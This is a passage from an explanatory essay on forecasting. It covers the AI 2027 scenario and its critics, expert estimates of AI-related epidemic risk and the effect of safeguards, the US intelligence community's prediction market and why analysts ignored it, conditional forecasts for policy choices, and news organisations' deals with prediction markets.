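Subtracting one median date from another can also mislead. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland gave a median of 2032 for an AI that automates coding and 2035 for one that beats top experts at nearly every mental task. His median for the time between them is about 1.25 years, rather than the three a listener would assume, because both forecasts allow for very long delays, which add up and push the later median back.

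Unlike a list of probabilities, a scenario shows how one event could lead to another, so a reader who disagrees has to say which step doesn't follow. Lifland said that the format also forces the writers to work out what each government and company would do.

### Where critics thought it broke

Inference Magazine's detailed review of *AI 2027* accepted the team's credentials and expected very capable programming agents soon, but objected to how fast the scenario moves after that. By the reviewer's account, the length of task an agent can complete in the scenario grows from four hours to two years and seven months during 2026. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about ten doublings in twelve months. METR had measured a doubling every seven months, which would give fewer than two in the same period.

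A larger disagreement was about what limits AI research. In March 2027 the story's leading company runs 200,000 copies of an AI as good as its best programmer, and its research speeds up fivefold. The reviewer argued that companies are short of chips to run experiments on, and that extra programmers would mostly have to wait for them. He guessed that the speed-up would be between 1.2-fold and threefold. The authors had allowed for a shortage of chips but expected the AI programmers to use them much better by catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early. The reviewer replied that if such savings were large, companies would already have hired people to make them.

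He also doubted that AI companies would earn enough to pay for all this. In AI 2027, the leading company takes in $120 billion by the second quarter of 2027, whereas OpenAI expected $125 billion in 2029. So far, this criticism has held up less well. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. A member of the AI 2027 team later said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

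The review's last major objection was to the story's politics. In the story, American officials are jubilant at the prospect of a decisive lead over China. The reviewer thought real governments would be frightened, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might do something desperate. Nobody can check the political part of the story yet, and skill at forecasting the speed of AI gives little reason to trust it.

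Other critics found faults in the model behind the dates. Lifland told AXRP that a reader, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems directly, and that the blogger titotal had made good points that led the team to change the model. But he rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of modelling has little value.

### The authors grade themselves

Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the group's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. The 65% is a speed, not the share of predictions that came true. The fast part of the scenario begins in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the fast part would begin in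 late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power to slow, and when it adjusted for this, its model gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The boost that AI gives to AI research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large that boost had been at the start.

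The 65% also depended on how the group averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep these seven from dominating, the group averaged within each category first, which gave a result between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group's method was reasonable, and it gave the least flattering of the three results.

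The group had also shared a graph that contained a mistake. The length of programming tasks that AI could do was growing at 66% of the pace expected from the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model the graph was supposed to show. Anyone who used the graph to check whether AI 2027 was on track would have got the wrong answer.

Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may have come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the failed one on SWE-bench. The group also grades itself generously in places. The story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now estimates the real lead at two months at most. This clear miss on a central feature of the plot did not affect the percentage because the group graded it only in words.

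The group has changed its dates repeatedly. The table, from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), shows the median year in which each man expected AGI at the time. The oldest entries are approximate because the two did not always define AGI in the same way.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
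| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the latest change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo was rolling back his "timeline for AI doom". The group complained that such articles compared his old most likely year with a new median, or mistook Lifland's later dates for his. His median had moved two to three years later, and he still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its medians prominently. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late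 2029 to mid-2028.

### Who read it

Lifland told AXRP that the attention *AI 2027* received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on while America paused.

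People who wanted AI 2027 to make the case for caution could find the vice president's answer encouraging or discouraging. He treated a pause as something a government might consider, but he went straight to the race with China, which is also the main plot of AI 2027 and was meant there as a warning. American officials had seen technology as a contest with China long before the scenario came out in April 2025, so it may not have influenced his answer at all. The interview is good evidence that he paid attention to the scenario, but not that it changed a policy.

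Lifland said that people have started working on AI safety because they read AI 2027, an effect that is easier to believe. He was disappointed that little good research had built on it. He also thought the title had led readers to focus on the date, though he considers the speed of progress after AI automates coding at least as important.

### A fivefold increase in the risk of an epidemic

AI 2027 told a story, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute, in its study of AI and epidemics, asked for probabilities under several stated conditions. According to a *TIME* article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked for the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It then asked how the answer would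 change if large language models, the systems behind chatbots, passed various tests by early 2026.

The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
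| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protection against users who try to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought the two together would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk. This makes the study more useful to an official than an estimate of the risk alone, because it links the risk to steps a government could take. The experts had no past cases to check their estimates of the risk or the safeguards' effect against.

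Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Forecasters had again underestimated benchmark results, but here the mistake directly affected the risk estimate, because the 1.5% applied once AI had passed the test.

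The study asked specialists what they would think if certain things happened, so the 1.5% figure does not show that the risk had already risen to that level. Inside Telecom's *AI Could Be Behind the Next Deadly Pandemic* nevertheless told readers that AI tools "now allow non-experts to engineer deadly pandemics", although the study had not tested any non-experts.

Whether the specialists should have moved to 1.5% is a harder question. A forecaster's overall estimate has to be the average of her estimates with and without the condition, weighted by how likely she thinks the condition is. Suppose an expert gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test. She can't give a pass more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If she gives it 10%, her estimate without a pass must be about 0.17%. (Group medians need not follow this rule.) Once AI passes, she has to move to 1.5% to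 be consistent, unless she learns something else from how it passed. For example, she may have assumed that only a very capable AI could pass, and an early pass by a less capable one would show that the test was easier than she thought.

A later experiment supports this second interpretation. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, with materials but few instructions, to try three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It chose at random who could use AI models from mid-2025 and who had only the internet. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

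| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters, who had earlier underestimated what AI could do on a test, overestimated how much it would help a beginner with laboratory work. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Unlike in the first study, the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so the figures from the two studies are not strictly comparable.

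The small change was reasonable because, with 153 participants, the two success rates amount to about five people without AI and four with it, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The study also used models from summer 2025. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if a repeat with newer models found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median answer was 0.7%, less than half the 1.5% that experts in the first study had given when asked about a written test.

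### From a forecast to a cost

Policy analysts often need to estimate damage as well as probability, and the damage estimate can rest mostly on assumptions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report, combined historical cases, expert estimates and reference classes in a simple model. It assumed that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering students to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that a separate study of how attackers would operate also gave worrying results. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equated this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

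Half a percentage point amounts to 10,000 expected deaths only if the average epidemic kills about two million people. If it killed 100,000, the threshold in the institute's study, the same probabilities would give 500 expected deaths. The report's reviewers, who included experts and forecasters, arrived at similar median ranges, and the report stressed that all the forecasts were highly uncertain. A minister who sees only the $120 billion figure would not know how much it depends on the assumed size of the epidemic.

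### Do the forecasters' ties inflate the risk?

Inference Magazine suggested that AI 2027 could also be read as speculative fiction that grew out of the beliefs of people in and around the AI companies. This is a version of the common criticism that a community already worried about AI funds forecasts of AI risk, supplies many of the forecasters, and then cites the results as independent evidence.

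Some AI forecasters have ties to effective altruism, policy work and AI investment. Open Philanthropy has funded both Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, and about 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to an effective altruist meetup. Thomas Larsen and Jonas Vollmer both worked on AI 2027. Larsen used to run the Center for AI Policy, which advises politicians, and Vollmer works for an investment fund that bought into Anthropic early. In his introduction, Alexander listed that investment among the team's credentials, as a practical kind of successful forecasting. A sceptical reader could equally call it a conflict of interest, though it is unclear which way it would bias the forecasts. Investors gain if people believe that AI will soon be powerful, but they could lose if fear of it leads to strict regulation.

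In 2021, Lifland deliberately gave less weight to short AI timelines because he thought people who already believed in them were more likely to be drawn to AI safety. By mid-2024, his median forecast for AGI had fallen to 2035, and he attributes part of the last drop to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Those people may have had better arguments, but outsiders should not treat similar dates from several members of one circle as independent opinions.

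The superforecasters' low figures are evidence against the cruder form of the charge, that the institute produces only frightening numbers to suit a funder. The institute published them alongside the experts' higher ones, and in its later project on AI risk it reported an even lower estimate from the sceptics. Funders could still influence which dangers the institute studies or whom it recruits. The tournament also fits quite well with a subtler version of the charge, that belonging to the community raises people's estimates, because far fewer of the superforecasters had attended a meetup and their estimate was much lower. But the experts also knew more about AI, so the comparison can't show whether membership of the community or knowledge of the subject raised their estimates. A better test would compare AI experts who have attended such meetups with AI experts who have not.

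In other results, superforecasters were not consistently more sceptical than experts. In the epidemic study, their answers were similar to the biologists'. On the monthly panel, they gave a higher chance than the experts did of AI causing a smaller disaster by 2050. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave lower estimates than the specialists for most biological catastrophes but a slightly higher one for natural diseases, 1% compared with 0.85%. Their low figure for extinction by AI therefore seems to reflect a judgement about that danger rather than a habit of giving low numbers.

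The forecasts scored so far do not show a consistent bias towards alarm. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, whereas AI 2027 overestimated progress overall. In the laboratory experiment, the group with the least alarming forecasts was the most accurate, which supports the critics. But biosecurity specialists, who are probably closer to the debate on AI risk than virologists, forecast more accurately than virologists how many novices would succeed. That comparison is suggestive at best, because it included only 17 virologists.

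A forecasting group that also campaigns may be suspected of choosing its dates for effect. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland had told AXRP that the group's next scenario would be partly a recommendation, with the American government acting as the group hoped it would. Someone who believes that a disaster is likely has good reason to try to prevent it, so such campaigning is not dishonest. The group has also moved its dates both later and sooner since 2025, which one would not expect if it chose them for effect.

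The group's campaign could nevertheless make its forecasts impossible to score. The group now says its dates assume that AI advances as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it. If governments take the group's advice and superintelligence has not arrived by 2035, nobody will be able to tell from the date alone whether the forecast was wrong or the policy worked.

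## Why do governments pay for forecasts and then not use them?

AI 2027 reached the vice president although no government had asked for it. For about ten years, American intelligence agencies ran the classified prediction market that Goldstein's team compared with the Good Judgment Project, but their analysts hardly ever used its forecasts.

In 2010, IARPA, which also funded the tournament that produced the superforecasters, launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market with an office of the Director of National Intelligence. Employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could trade in it, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, estimate that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. Their source is a January 2018 briefing, so the final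 total was probably higher. One person they interviewed thought that, over the market's whole life, analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports, the kind agencies send to policymakers.

The market also had no agency willing to keep running it. IARPA develops new methods and then looks for another agency to run them. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the intelligence agencies, took over the market but later returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job either, and the funding ran out in 2020. The tournament's forecasts had even less effect. Its training course circulated among analysts, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include its forecasts in a finished report.

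This history partly explains why a government would pay for forecasts and then ignore them. A research agency pays for experiments, and an experiment can succeed even if no official needs the result. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) say that some American programmes advanced the science of forecasting without a clear user in mind. They add that policymakers can see the benefit of a stealth aircraft more easily than the benefit of a better probability.

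### Was the market better than the reports?

Officials lost something by ignoring the market only if it could have improved on what they already read. Samotin and colleagues treat as established that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, citing a single test, Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018).

Stastny and Lehner turned statements from 41 highly regarded reports into 99 questions for the market. Most such statements are too vague to score. In an invented example, analysts write with "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence, and that one armed group might confront another's militia. The matching market question is whether fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people within one week before a set date.

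The researchers asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and state the probability that each one implied. Between one and four analysts did this for each question. On average, their figures were 0.416 away from the outcome, while the market's price on the same day was 0.302 away. Newer information can explain only part of the gap, because the analysts' average error fell only to 0.394 when they adjusted their figures for events since publication. Neither source was well calibrated. For example, the market gave 15 events a chance of between 60% and 80%, and only four of them happened.

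In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data and found something Stastny and Lehner had not reported. Before opening the reports, the five readers, working alone, had made forecasts about as accurate as those of a market with thousands of participants. Their average Brier score was 0.194, against the market's 0.188. After they read the reports, their score improved to 0.150, though their slight lead over the market could be due to chance. Mandel also found that the probabilities the readers attributed to the reports were strongly correlated with their own opinions, so the test may not have measured the reports' accuracy at all.

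If the problem was that readers struggled to get a probability out of a report, officials would have struggled too, because they have to read the same prose. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the probabilities that readers inferred differed by at least 50 percentage points. Two officials could therefore read the same report and disagree about whether it described an event as likely. The evidence that the market beat the analysts is weak, but the market would still have been useful as a precise second opinion.

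### What 25 insiders blamed

Samotin and colleagues held half-hour interviews with 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out why analysts had not used the market. All had produced or used intelligence and had first-hand knowledge of the market or the tournament. They had spent a median of 12 years in government, and their jobs ranged from regional analyst to ambassador and national security adviser.

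The researchers took five possible explanations from earlier scholarship and judged which ones each interviewee's answers supported. An interview could count towards more than one, and the average was 1.8.

| Explanation | What it means | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts gain nothing in their careers by using the forecasts | 15 (60%) |
| Lack of interest | Officials don't find numerical probabilities useful | 14 (56%) |
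| Perceived accuracy | People don't know or don't believe that the forecasts are accurate | 12 (48%) |
| Ease of use | The platform takes too much time or trouble | 2 (8%) |
| Lack of transparency | People can't see how the forecasts came about | 2 (8%) |

The differences between the top three are too small to rank them. Several interviewees said that no agency was responsible for getting new methods adopted across the intelligence community. Others thought that analysts had something to lose. The prediction market gave a junior analyst's trade as much weight as her manager's, and one interviewee suspected that mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes. Another said he had not used the forecasts as an analyst because he took the participants for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".

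The sample probably leans towards people who like forecasting, because the researchers found most of them through forecasting projects or their own academic contacts. Horowitz also directed Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania that had supported the creation of a new government forecasting platform. Enthusiasts may be more likely to blame an organisation for ignoring forecasts than to blame the forecasts, though their answers could still be right.

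The main question was also flawed, because the researchers asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, not why the old one had failed. Someone who answers "find a senior sponsor" has suggested a remedy, but the lack of a sponsor may not have been the cause. The 8% for transparency looks too low for a similar reason. When the researchers asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most people wanted to know about the method, and others about who had taken part or what evidence they had used.

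"Lack of interest" covers both officials who ignore information that would help them and officials who correctly see that it wouldn't. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Samotin and colleagues count both responses as lack of interest, but both interviewees were criticising the forecasts, and a campaign to win over officials would not address either criticism.

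### The remedies they proposed

Most of the people who mentioned lack of interest thought a "champion" could solve it, meaning a senior official who controls money or insists on seeing the crowd's forecast. One suggested printing some of the forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the president, because other offices would then want the same attention for their work. Another thought a few stories about forecasts that had changed a decision would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy would.

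Sixty per cent would require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Everyone wanted to invite allied countries. Of the 18 people who gave an opinion on secrecy, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one. The National Intelligence Council had already given up the market once, and it got eight votes to run the platform. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was the most popular choice, with ten.

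However, a champion can leave, and the forecasting can then stop. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google stopped using its internal prediction market after its main advocates left the company, although it later started a new one. Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped when its collaboration with academics ended. A formal requirement would last longer than one person's enthusiasm, but officials could still ignore the forecasts.

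Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), researchers at RAND, have since suggested a less ambitious approach in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*. They would build forecasting into methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teams, in which colleagues argue from an opponent's point of view. Analysts might find this less threatening than a rival system that ranks them.

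### Other government attempts

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had tried something similar before the intelligence agencies did, but politicians stopped it. Its Policy Analysis Market was meant to forecast political and military instability in the Middle East. *Let's Bet on the Next Big Policy Crisis* (Brooks and Rosenzweig, 2021) reports that two senators called it a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" at a press conference in 2003. The Pentagon dropped the project a day after its announcement, by Mandel's account, and John Poindexter, who led the office responsible, soon retired.

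The senators objected to letting people profit from violence. A trader might even bet on an assassination and then arrange it. Nobody had time to find out whether the forecasts would be accurate or useful, so the episode is evidence mainly about the politics of betting on deaths. This objection applied less to the classified market of 2010, because its traders bet points rather than money.

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a British government team that supports and trains intelligence analysts, has run the Cosmic Bazaar since it opened in April 2020. The team's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* traces the team's origin to Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers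 and spies forecasting whether China would invade Taiwan, how far Arctic sea ice would shrink and how far Covid rates would fall. According to The Economist, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts in about a year, and 41 government departments took part.

Ciocca and colleagues call Cosmic Bazaar a success and recommend that the United States learn from it. But these figures measure participation, which was also high in the American market. How often ministers or senior officials used a forecast matters more, but that number is not public. In February 2023 INFER (2023), the platform on which Samotsvety had competed, announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their forecasters identical questions about science and technology. INFER's page for the joint questions gives a closing date of 1 January 2024. It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar still operates.

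INFER has closed. The platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. In autumn 2021, American intelligence officials announced that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again, and Ciocca and colleagues list INFER as the council's new platform.

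In May 2025 RAND (2025) still said its Forecasting Initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecaster on policy questions. By August 2026 the initiative's website was a read-only archive, with a notice that the programme had ended but no reason or closing date. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts. The archive keeps the leaderboards, so forecasters such as the members of Samotsvety can still cite their scores.

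Public examples of a forecast changing a government decision are hard to find. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) lists work on Russian disinformation before the German elections, China's ability to make advanced chip-making machines, and security in Africa. In each case it describes how forecasts would support research or advice, but names no decision that they changed. A programme seeking funding has good reason to publicise any such example it can, though secrecy could hide some successes.

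### Are officials or forecasts at fault?

Some forecasters think the forecasts themselves are the problem. Responding to the findings of Samotin and colleagues in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Michael Story calls the forecasting community's emphasis on institutional obstacles "self-serving". Story worked on the Good Judgment Project and remains proud of it. He says that bureaucracy and ignorance slow down every new technology, but that he often hears from leaders who are keen to set up a tournament or market, and he nearly always advises them not to.

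One of Story's reasons is that good tournament questions are often of little use for policy. Players want simple, fair questions whose outcomes nobody can dispute. His example is whether North Korea will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a certain date. A minister wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it. The missile forecast helps a little with judging the threat and hardly at all with deciding how to respond. Forecasters also answer only the questions organisers ask, so they may never warn about a danger that nobody has thought of.

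Story puts the cost of an internal project at six figures or more, and few employees enjoy forecasting enough to keep it going. He thinks tournaments are most useful for finding good forecasters, who can then explain a subject in their own words. He compares them to wrestling at the ancient Olympics, which showed who was strong but was not a way to fight a war. He also has a commercial interest here, because at the time of writing he was working with the Swift Centre, which offers briefings that combine forecasts with written comments.

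Companies' experience supports part of his case. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, all members of Samotsvety, reviewed companies' use of prediction markets for the lending company Upstart. They found that Microsoft, Ford, Intel and many other well-known companies had tried these markets, but most early adopters dropped them after a trial. Their review advises against internal markets in most circumstances. Companies want to make money and don't have intelligence agencies' secrecy rules, so the peculiarities of spy agencies can't entirely explain the American market's failure.

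But companies have office politics too. In an experiment at Siemens, an internal prediction market forecast that a software project would definitely miss its deadline, although the company's planning tools suggested that it could be met. A forecast like that could be valuable and still anger everyone who had promised to finish on time. Yagudin and colleagues say they are much surer that companies abandon these markets than of why.

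The review also suggests judging whether a forecast is worth paying for by how much it improves decisions. An accurate forecast that doesn't change a decision usually has little value. But even if a company's decisions became 20% better, its managers might not notice and might cancel the project that produced the improvement.

A probability also leaves out much of what an official needs. In an account by Story that IFP quotes, Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser during the pandemic, got the most use from explanations of how the epidemic worked and what effects different measures would probably have, rather than from forecasts. The account is second-hand, but Cummings was hardly hostile to forecasting, so his view is hard to dismiss as bureaucratic resistance. Suzanne Raine, a former British counter-terrorism official, objects that forecasting neglects how people can change the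 future.

Forecasters often do explain their forecasts. Participants in the RAND platform and its predecessors wrote 183,752 explanations. But no minister will read that many, so somebody has to turn them into a short account of why an event might happen. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that neither the American market nor the tournament had done this systematically.

The two explanations probably reinforce each other. Without an agency in charge, nobody is responsible for finding out which decisions are coming up and writing questions about them. The forecasts then look irrelevant, so senior officials see no reason to support the project. If so, a champion would have to change the questions as well as promote the forecasts. Cosmic Bazaar could provide a test because it had an agency in charge, unlike the American market, but the British government would have to publish how officials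 have used it.

### From a vague worry to a choice

Forecasters can make their forecasts more relevant by asking what would happen under each option an official is considering. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) describes a hypothetical school board with $10 million to spend on one of three literacy programmes. For each programme, traders bet on whether test scores will rise by a set amount if the board chooses it. The board picks the programme with the highest price and cancels the bets on the other two.

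Foreign policy is harder, but an official can proceed in much the same way. Suppose she is worried that a country is "getting dangerous". She first has to say what her government could do about it. Here, it could spend $40 million on a mission to monitor a ceasefire between two armed groups. She then needs an event that would matter to the decision, and chooses fighting between the groups that kills at least 100 people in one week before the end of the year. She asks the forecasters for two probabilities.

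| Decision | Chance of serious fighting |
|---|---|
| The government sends the mission | 12% |
| The government doesn't send it | 20% |

If she had asked only for the overall chance of fighting, forecasters who thought the mission had a 25% chance of going ahead would have answered 18%. She could not have told from that figure whether to spend the money. The two separate forecasts imply that the mission would cut the risk by eight percentage points, so it is worth spending $40 million on it if her government values preventing the fighting at more than $500 million ($40 million divided by 0.08).

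The example also shows when the interviewee who saw little difference between 20% and 40% would be right. Suppose the mission always removes two-fifths of the risk. With a 40% risk beforehand, the mission cuts it by 16 points and is worth sending if prevention is worth more than $250 million. An official who values prevention at $1 billion would send the mission at either level of risk, so a more precise forecast would not help her decide. If she values it at $300 million, she would send the mission at 40% but not at 20%, so her decision could depend on the forecast.

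However, these figures show the mission's effect only if the forecasters ignore what the minister's decision would imply about conditions in the country. Governments tend to send monitors when a situation already looks bad. Suppose the country is equally likely to be calm or tense when the minister decides. Without the mission, the chance of serious fighting is 5% if the country is calm and 35% if it is tense. The mission lowers these chances to 3% and 21%. The averages are 20% without it and 12% with it, as in the table.

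Now suppose the government would send the mission in 10% of the calm cases and 80% of the tense ones. Most missions would then go to a tense country. Forecasters who answered the official's question correctly would give a 19% chance of fighting if the government sends the mission and 10% if it doesn't. The mission would seem to nearly double the risk of fighting, although it reduces that risk by two-fifths in both calm and tense cases. The official can limit this distortion by asking just before the decision, when the forecasters know as much as the minister does. That is difficult if the minister has secret intelligence that the forecasters lack.

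Only one of the two forecasts can be scored. If the government sends the mission, nobody will find out what would have happened without it. A forecaster could build a good record on the policies that governments adopt while being badly wrong about those they reject, and an official needs both forecasts to compare the options.

The threshold also doesn't distinguish between levels of severity. A week in which 99 people die doesn't count, and a war that kills 50,000 counts the same as one that kills 100. The official could add questions about higher death tolls, refugees or attacks on the monitors, but each one takes money and the forecasters' time. She would still have to decide how many lives or how much money a given risk is worth, which is a political judgement that forecasters can't make for her, however good their record.

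The 12% and 20% forecasts also cover only the options the official has thought of. A forecaster's explanation could give her an idea that the percentages could not. Suppose a forecaster tells her that most of the danger comes from a dispute over a single road, and that the monitors would help mainly by patrolling it. She might then ask whether the two groups would accept a joint patrol, which could cost far less than $40 million.

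## How do journalists use forecasts, and what makes them hesitate?

Unlike intelligence analysts, who had little to gain from citing a crowd's forecast, many newsrooms have something to gain, because several of the largest American news companies have signed contracts with prediction markets since late 2025. Forecasters who can offer newsrooms only a good record appear in the press much less often than these markets.

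### Who signed, and on what terms

CNN announced an agreement with Kalshi in December 2025. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) reported that the network would receive live prices, show them in an on-screen ticker and use no other prediction market. Kalshi's chief executive said CNN would not pay for the data. According to Public Notice's *How Kalshi infects the news*, which cites The Wrap and The New Yorker, Kalshi pays CNN.

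CNBC also signed with Kalshi that month, as TheWrap's *Inside Media’s Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets* reported. In January 2026 Dow Jones signed an exclusive agreement with Polymarket covering the *Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's*, *MarketWatch* and *Investor's Business Daily*, according to the announcement reproduced in Barchart's *Polymarket and Dow Jones, Publisher of The Wall Street Journal*. Hindustan Times' *WSJ, Dow Jones tie up with Polymarket for supply of trading data* added that Polymarket's prices would appear in print as well as online. Fox followed in the spring with what TV Technology's *Fox Jumps Into Prediction Markets with Kalshi Integration* called a "sponsored integration". Under its own agreement with Kalshi, the Associated Press instead supplies the company with vote counts and race calls, according to Mediaite's *AP Announces It’s Teaming Up With Prediction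 Market Site Kalshi*.

The companies involved in deals between news organizations and prediction markets have mostly not disclosed who pays whom, or how much, according to *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket piled on media deals ahead of the midterms* (2026) gives some details. CNBC tells its readers that its relationship with Kalshi "includes customer acquisition and a minority investment". CNN has no stake in Kalshi and earns nothing from new customers or their trades, according to a person who knows the arrangement. CBS News took Kalshi on as a sponsor shortly before the midterms.

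Prediction market companies want respectability as well as customers. Sports betting made up almost 90% of Kalshi's trading in 2025, and more than a dozen states have sued prediction markets for running illegal gambling businesses. The companies say they are federally supervised financial exchanges. *CJR* suggests that they can make this case more easily if well-known news organisations use their prices on politics and the economy.

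### How the numbers reach the audience

CNN has a regular segment called "The Odds", in which its chief data analyst, Harry Enten, discusses Kalshi's prices. Pharyngula's *Kalshi is not evidence* (2026), a hostile blog post from July, reports at least 115 such segments since December, or about one every two days. The journalist Judd Legum told WNYC Studios' *Predicting the News* that the ticker can run beneath a discussion of almost anything, including whether a genocide is taking place in Gaza. The *Wall Street Journal* displays a "Featured Prediction Market" on its homepage. In a footnote, the newspaper mentions the commercial relationship and says that its editors choose the data.

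The networks were more cautious about election night in November 2026. CNN planned not to show the odds on its electronic map or mention them on air, so that it could concentrate on the results. Fox News said its agreement "excludes any political coverage", although the spring announcement had promised data for political stories.

Forecasters without such contracts get occasional press attention. *The Economist* has printed Good Judgment's forecasts in its annual preview of the year ahead. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) used the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament to help judge between experts who disagreed. François Chollet, who created a well-known AI test, had come to expect faster progress, while Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, had become more pessimistic about one important skill. The writer, who knew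 less than either of them, thought scored tournaments were among the most promising ways to settle such disagreements.

The *Vox* headline also overstated the experts' error when it said, "They were all wrong." The experts had given probabilities, and on one of the AI tests the median expert gave the actual result a 43.5% chance, which is unimpressive but hardly wrong.

### Why a probability makes awkward news

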